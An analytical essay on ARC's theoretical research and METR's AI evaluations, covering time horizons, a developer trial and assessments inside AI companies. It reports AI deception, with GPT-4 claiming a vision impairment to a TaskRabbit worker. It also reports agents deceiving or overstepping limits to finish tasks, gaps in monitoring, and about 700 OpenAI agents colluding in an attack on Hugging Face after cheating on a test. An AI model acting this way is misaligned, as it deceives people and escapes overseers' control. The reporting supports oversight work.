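ARC's strongest result is about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates cumulants layer by layer, without running the network.

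For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and to fairly demanding accuracy targets (ε² of order 1/n² or smaller).

They also tested ordinary networks built from max(0, z) neurons, with 256 neurons per layer. With the same amount of computation, the method's error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for those with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons measure computation by counting arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that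 the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it for hardware.

The result on rare events is more relevant to safety. About 5,700 samples are useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in 5,700. With a similar amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that with a relative error below 30%. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

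ARC has had similar success with "expectations of random products", which it describes as a relatively general approach to several estimation problems. These include the chance that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every vector in a random list, the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of 1s and −1s (calculated like the determinant, but adding every product rather than subtracting some). Such problems are useful for developing the theory, but they are even less like a trained AI model.

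To improve on its own methods, ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes and started with random networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, where its methods struggle. It allowed any technique, including sampling, but strongly expected the best entries to use mechanistic ones. The prize total has since grown to more than $150,000 over two phases, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*.

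Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026), a write-up by an entrant with the username skibidi toilet, gives the computing budget as 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough to run the network roughly 65,000 times. Its method uses cubature, which normally means running the function at carefully chosen points and taking a weighted average, so it is closer to clever sampling than to what ARC has in mind. If methods like this win, ARC will have learned that its approach isn't yet the best for deep networks, even random ones.

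### Results for trained networks

ARC's results for trained networks are much more limited. In 2025, it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained.

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully explained a 10-parameter model by working through its geometry, and predicted its error rate of about one in 13,000 almost exactly. It more or less understands a 32-parameter model. After a lot of work on a 432-parameter model that is right 95.3% of the time, ARC knows what several of the neurons do, but cannot use this to estimate the model's accuracy well.

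ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger models in the collection. Frontier models are far larger still, with trillions of parameters. That difference may matter less than it seems if ARC finds an automatic method, because a method that works at 432 parameters for the right reasons might also work on larger models with more computing power. ARC has not yet found such a method for models of any size.

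A commenter on Christiano's August 2026 post claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy directly from its weights and to have matched a sampled estimate exactly to six decimal places. The exact match is a reason to doubt the claim, because a sampled estimate has its own random error, and getting that error down to the sixth decimal place would take tens of billions of samples. The two numbers probably came from the same samples.

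### What a funder can check

A funder can check more of this work than one might expect for research on such distant problems. Anyone can read the proofs, run ARC's published code and compare its methods with sampling. A funder can also compare ARC's results with its 2021 goal. ARC did not come close to solving ELK by the end of 2022, but its counterexamples explained fairly clearly why the obvious approaches fail, so on a generous reading it met the weaker half of that goal.

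It is harder to tie the grants to particular results. At ARC's 2023 rate of spending on theory, the grants' total of $1,515,000 would have lasted about 19 months. The layer-by-layer method behind the 2026 paper first appeared in an appendix to the November 2022 paper, too early for the larger grant to have funded it. ARC did much of its work on anomaly detection and rare outputs during that grant's two years. ARC described its progress in 2025 as the fastest since at least 2022, which suggests that progress was slower during the grant period. In 2026, Wu and colleagues thanked the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project for funding.

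The grants may still have mattered by keeping a very small team together until it found a better research question. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the whole research area at one to ten full-time staff. But no AI system is yet known to be safer because of this work, since the methods don't work on any network that people use.

### Christiano's return and his two bets

Christiano left ARC in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. He returned as executive director in August 2026, while still spending one day a week at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

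The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, even if it is too long for a person to read. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if training can discover a complicated behaviour, a similar search should be able to discover why it works. He gives the second assumption less than even odds.

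The evidence so far bears mostly on the first bet, and only weakly. A random network contains no learned behaviour to explain, so beating sampling on one is weak evidence about whether explaining trained networks is computationally feasible. The 432-parameter model is a better test, and ARC is currently failing it.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. These include automatically explaining models trained on real-world data and answering questions about them that can't be answered by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of removing the risk completely would lower it from 20% to 18%, five times the reduction he estimates. He must therefore be allowing for the possibility that success wouldn't fully solve the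 problem, or that someone else would have achieved it anyway.

These are the judgements of someone who has just chosen to lead the project and is hiring for it, and no data could distinguish 20% from 19.6%. His other prediction is more useful to a funder. He says that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027.

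### Objections

Christiano raises one of the main arguments against working at ARC. In the 70–80% of cases where existing methods could work in principle, AI companies might still apply them badly, and a talented researcher could help them do it well instead. He answers that too few people are preparing for the cases where those methods fail. His answer is reasonable if the 10% estimate is about right, but much less so if the true figure is 1%.

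One reader called the plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the two aren't related. ARC's Winer acknowledges a more serious objection of this kind. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could explain them from the finished network. ARC proposes to watch the model during training and record structure as it forms. An outside evaluator who receives only the finished weights probably couldn't use this method, so AI companies would have to build it into training.

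Winer also admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into a better estimate. He writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

Another reader asked what use an explanation is if no person can read it. Christiano answered with the example of a chess program. If the program stopped trying to win, ARC's method would show this only as a drop in the program's estimated chance of winning. Similarly, people could use the method to estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate would jump if the model began a takeover attempt. This works only if the investigation could uncover the truth.

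Some readers doubted that alignment is a property of the network. One argued that it depends on what people meant, what they would accept and how events turn out, none of which is a fact about a model's weights. Christiano answered a similar question from another reader by saying that ARC is starting with computations whose meaning is precisely defined, and will move on to things people can observe. After that, ARC would have to identify hidden facts, such as whether a diamond is really in the vault, by treating them as the causes of what people observe. He has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

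## What the evaluations team has produced

ARC Evals tested models that companies were about to release, while ARC's theorists worked on questions that may take years to yield useful results. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the team got early access to it and to Anthropic's Claude to test whether either model was capable of autonomous replication.

### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

The researchers connected each model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested the models on parts of the larger task, such as making plans, installing a language model on a new server and getting people online to do small jobs. The models managed some of the parts but were too unreliable to combine them, and ARC Evals concluded that neither could replicate on its own. In August 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals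 reported a more systematic version of these tests, with 12 tasks and four AI agents (models with tools for acting on a computer). The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

The models had human help. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to avoid admitting that it was a machine. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions there, so the episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have done the same thing alone. The human help makes the overall conclusion a bit stronger, though, since the models failed even with it.

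In the system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged two gaps in ARC Evals' testing. ARC Evals couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks), and it never tested the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. A determined user might therefore have been able to do more with the released model than the researchers did with the early one. Tests like this can show that a model has an ability but can't rule one out, because researchers with better tools or more time might succeed where these failed.

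The result gave OpenAI no reason to delay GPT-4. It isn't clear how OpenAI would have responded to a worse result, because it had published no rule for that case.

### Safety policies

In September 2023, ARC Evals proposed a rule for AI companies that it called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company states in advance which abilities would be dangerous, regularly tests its models for them, and commits to having certain safeguards in place before it goes further. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to pause.

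METR writes in its account of its history that it prototyped this approach and that many AI developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. The adoption is easy to confirm, since by February 2025 METR could list published policies from Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

It is harder to confirm how much of this METR caused. The best evidence from outside METR is Anthropic's first policy, which appeared a week before ARC Evals' post, had the same name, and included a test for autonomous replication. The two organisations had almost certainly been discussing it. The evidence is weaker for the other companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies, and California now requires large developers to have one. Some companies might have written the same policy if METR had never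 existed.

At least one of these policies has affected a company's decision. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because the company could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. METR can claim some credit for the idea behind that decision, but its own tests were about autonomy and had little to do with weapons. Companies also write these policies themselves and can change them.

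### Time horizons

A policy that ties safeguards to abilities needs a measure of ability that keeps working as models improve. METR's best-known attempt is the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025, more than a year after leaving ARC. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method works like this:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. It times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.
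2. METR gives a model tools for acting on a computer, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each of the real tasks, for about 1,000 runs in all.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. In simplified form, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the human time and the fit determines h and k.
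5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is h.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from around two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about sevenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month rate.

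Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these recent values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

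Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon was almost the same. Opus 4.6's success rate falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. If the formula held at the extremes, it would succeed on about 30% of 48-hour tasks but would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

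The interval for Opus 4.6 is also very wide, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a gap that would take about 15 months to cross even at the faster rate of progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert checked the page on 6 October and found no later update. The measure is now least useful for the models people worry about most, because models have improved faster than METR has added longer tasks, which it has been building since 2025.

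#### Objections to the method

Critics often say the tasks are too tidy, and METR mostly agrees. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check. It also recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons themselves were very different.

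People also disagree about what a 50% horizon means for a single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a user can't run it twice on a task and expect one success.

METR defends the exponential trend by showing that, on data from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth hasn't started to slow, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they don't show when the trend will end.

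The human times may also be biased because METR counts only successful attempts, and the people who would have taken longest are probably the most likely to give up. Hard tasks may therefore look shorter than they are, which would make models look weaker. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because its contractors know less about a task than someone who does that work every day. Either bias could shift the horizon considerably without changing the trend much.

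The time horizon has attracted attention. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described days when the whole tech world seemed to be waiting for the next update to METR's graph. It is much harder to identify a decision that a company or government made because of the time horizon, perhaps because it measures general ability and someone still has to argue that a given horizon is dangerous.

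### The developer trial

A model can do well on test tasks without being much use at work. To measure usefulness directly, METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. The trial included 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The developers were experienced contributors to large open-source projects, and the tasks were real work on those projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

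Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them about 20%.

Random assignment lets METR say that the AI tools caused the slowdown, at least for the developers in the study. But there were only 16 developers, they knew their code very well, and they used the tools of early 2025. A beginner on an unfamiliar project might have benefited from the same tools.

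METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with around 40 developers by that autumn. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) rounds the original 19% slowdown to 20% and calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes it look less helpful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools.

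METR (2026) also ran a survey, in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates, of 1.4 to 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. They estimated that this gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey asked different people a different question, but the mismatch is a reason to discount its results. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

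The trial doesn't appear to have changed what any company or government did. Its most visible effect was on METR, which became warier of asking people how much AI helps them. That caution was useful when METR began to study whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### Assessments inside AI companies

Since January 2025, METR has argued that testing a model before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. METR therefore started to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

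METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

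METR used "motive" in a fairly limited sense, to mean that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It also found that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring found several new weaknesses. METR still thought these would be very hard for current models to exploit, because a monitor that read the models' reasoning would notice the planning.

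These findings required work inside the companies, because outsiders can test public models but can't see how a company uses its unreleased ones.

#### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews may have had a modest effect on what Anthropic publishes. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how the company uses its models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The expected changes suggest the review influenced the report, but there is no sign that it changed Anthropic's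 plans for the models.

In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Thresholds like this are central to the policies that ARC Evals proposed in 2023, and they don't work well if a company's models can cross one without the company recognising it.

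#### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR did that review as part of a longer study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

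Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a lot on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent jump. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so the objection that time horizons rely on tidy tasks applies here too.

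METR was confident that growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can do little to test the 80% figure.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might come soon, and METR found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

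It is too early to say whether the study has changed any decision. On 12 September, almost two months before METR published it, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, so the study's final conclusions can't have prompted him.

#### The OpenAI investigation

In August 2026, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators concluded that roughly 700 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, took part in an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that none of the agents alerted OpenAI to the coordination.

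OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of records and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned fixes were outside their scope. Because they had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

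Wijk and colleagues also wrote that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their decisions in drafting and redacting the report. They stood by their conclusions. Disclosing this helps, but readers still don't know what a tougher version would have included.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the assessment informed the company's own analysis, but does not say which of its fixes, if any, resulted from it. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate in September. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used one of METR's datasets to test monitoring systems. These examples suggest that governments take METR seriously, but none of them is a policy decision.

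#### The terms of access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information. In its November study, METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

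Most of the acceleration study took place before this announcement, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models for it. Later assessments should be a better test of the new terms.

The arrangement is probably the clearest example of METR's work influencing a company's decision, since Amodei had named METR as a suitable evaluator. Anthropic also had political reasons for it, having signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. It is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Without METR, Anthropic might have given a similar role to someone else, though few organisations had as much experience of this work.

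Giving outsiders this much access also creates a security risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR's public time-horizon work is fairly close to repeatable because METR publishes its analysis code and data, although some of its tasks are private. Its company assessments are much harder to repeat because another team would need the company's permission to see the same evidence.
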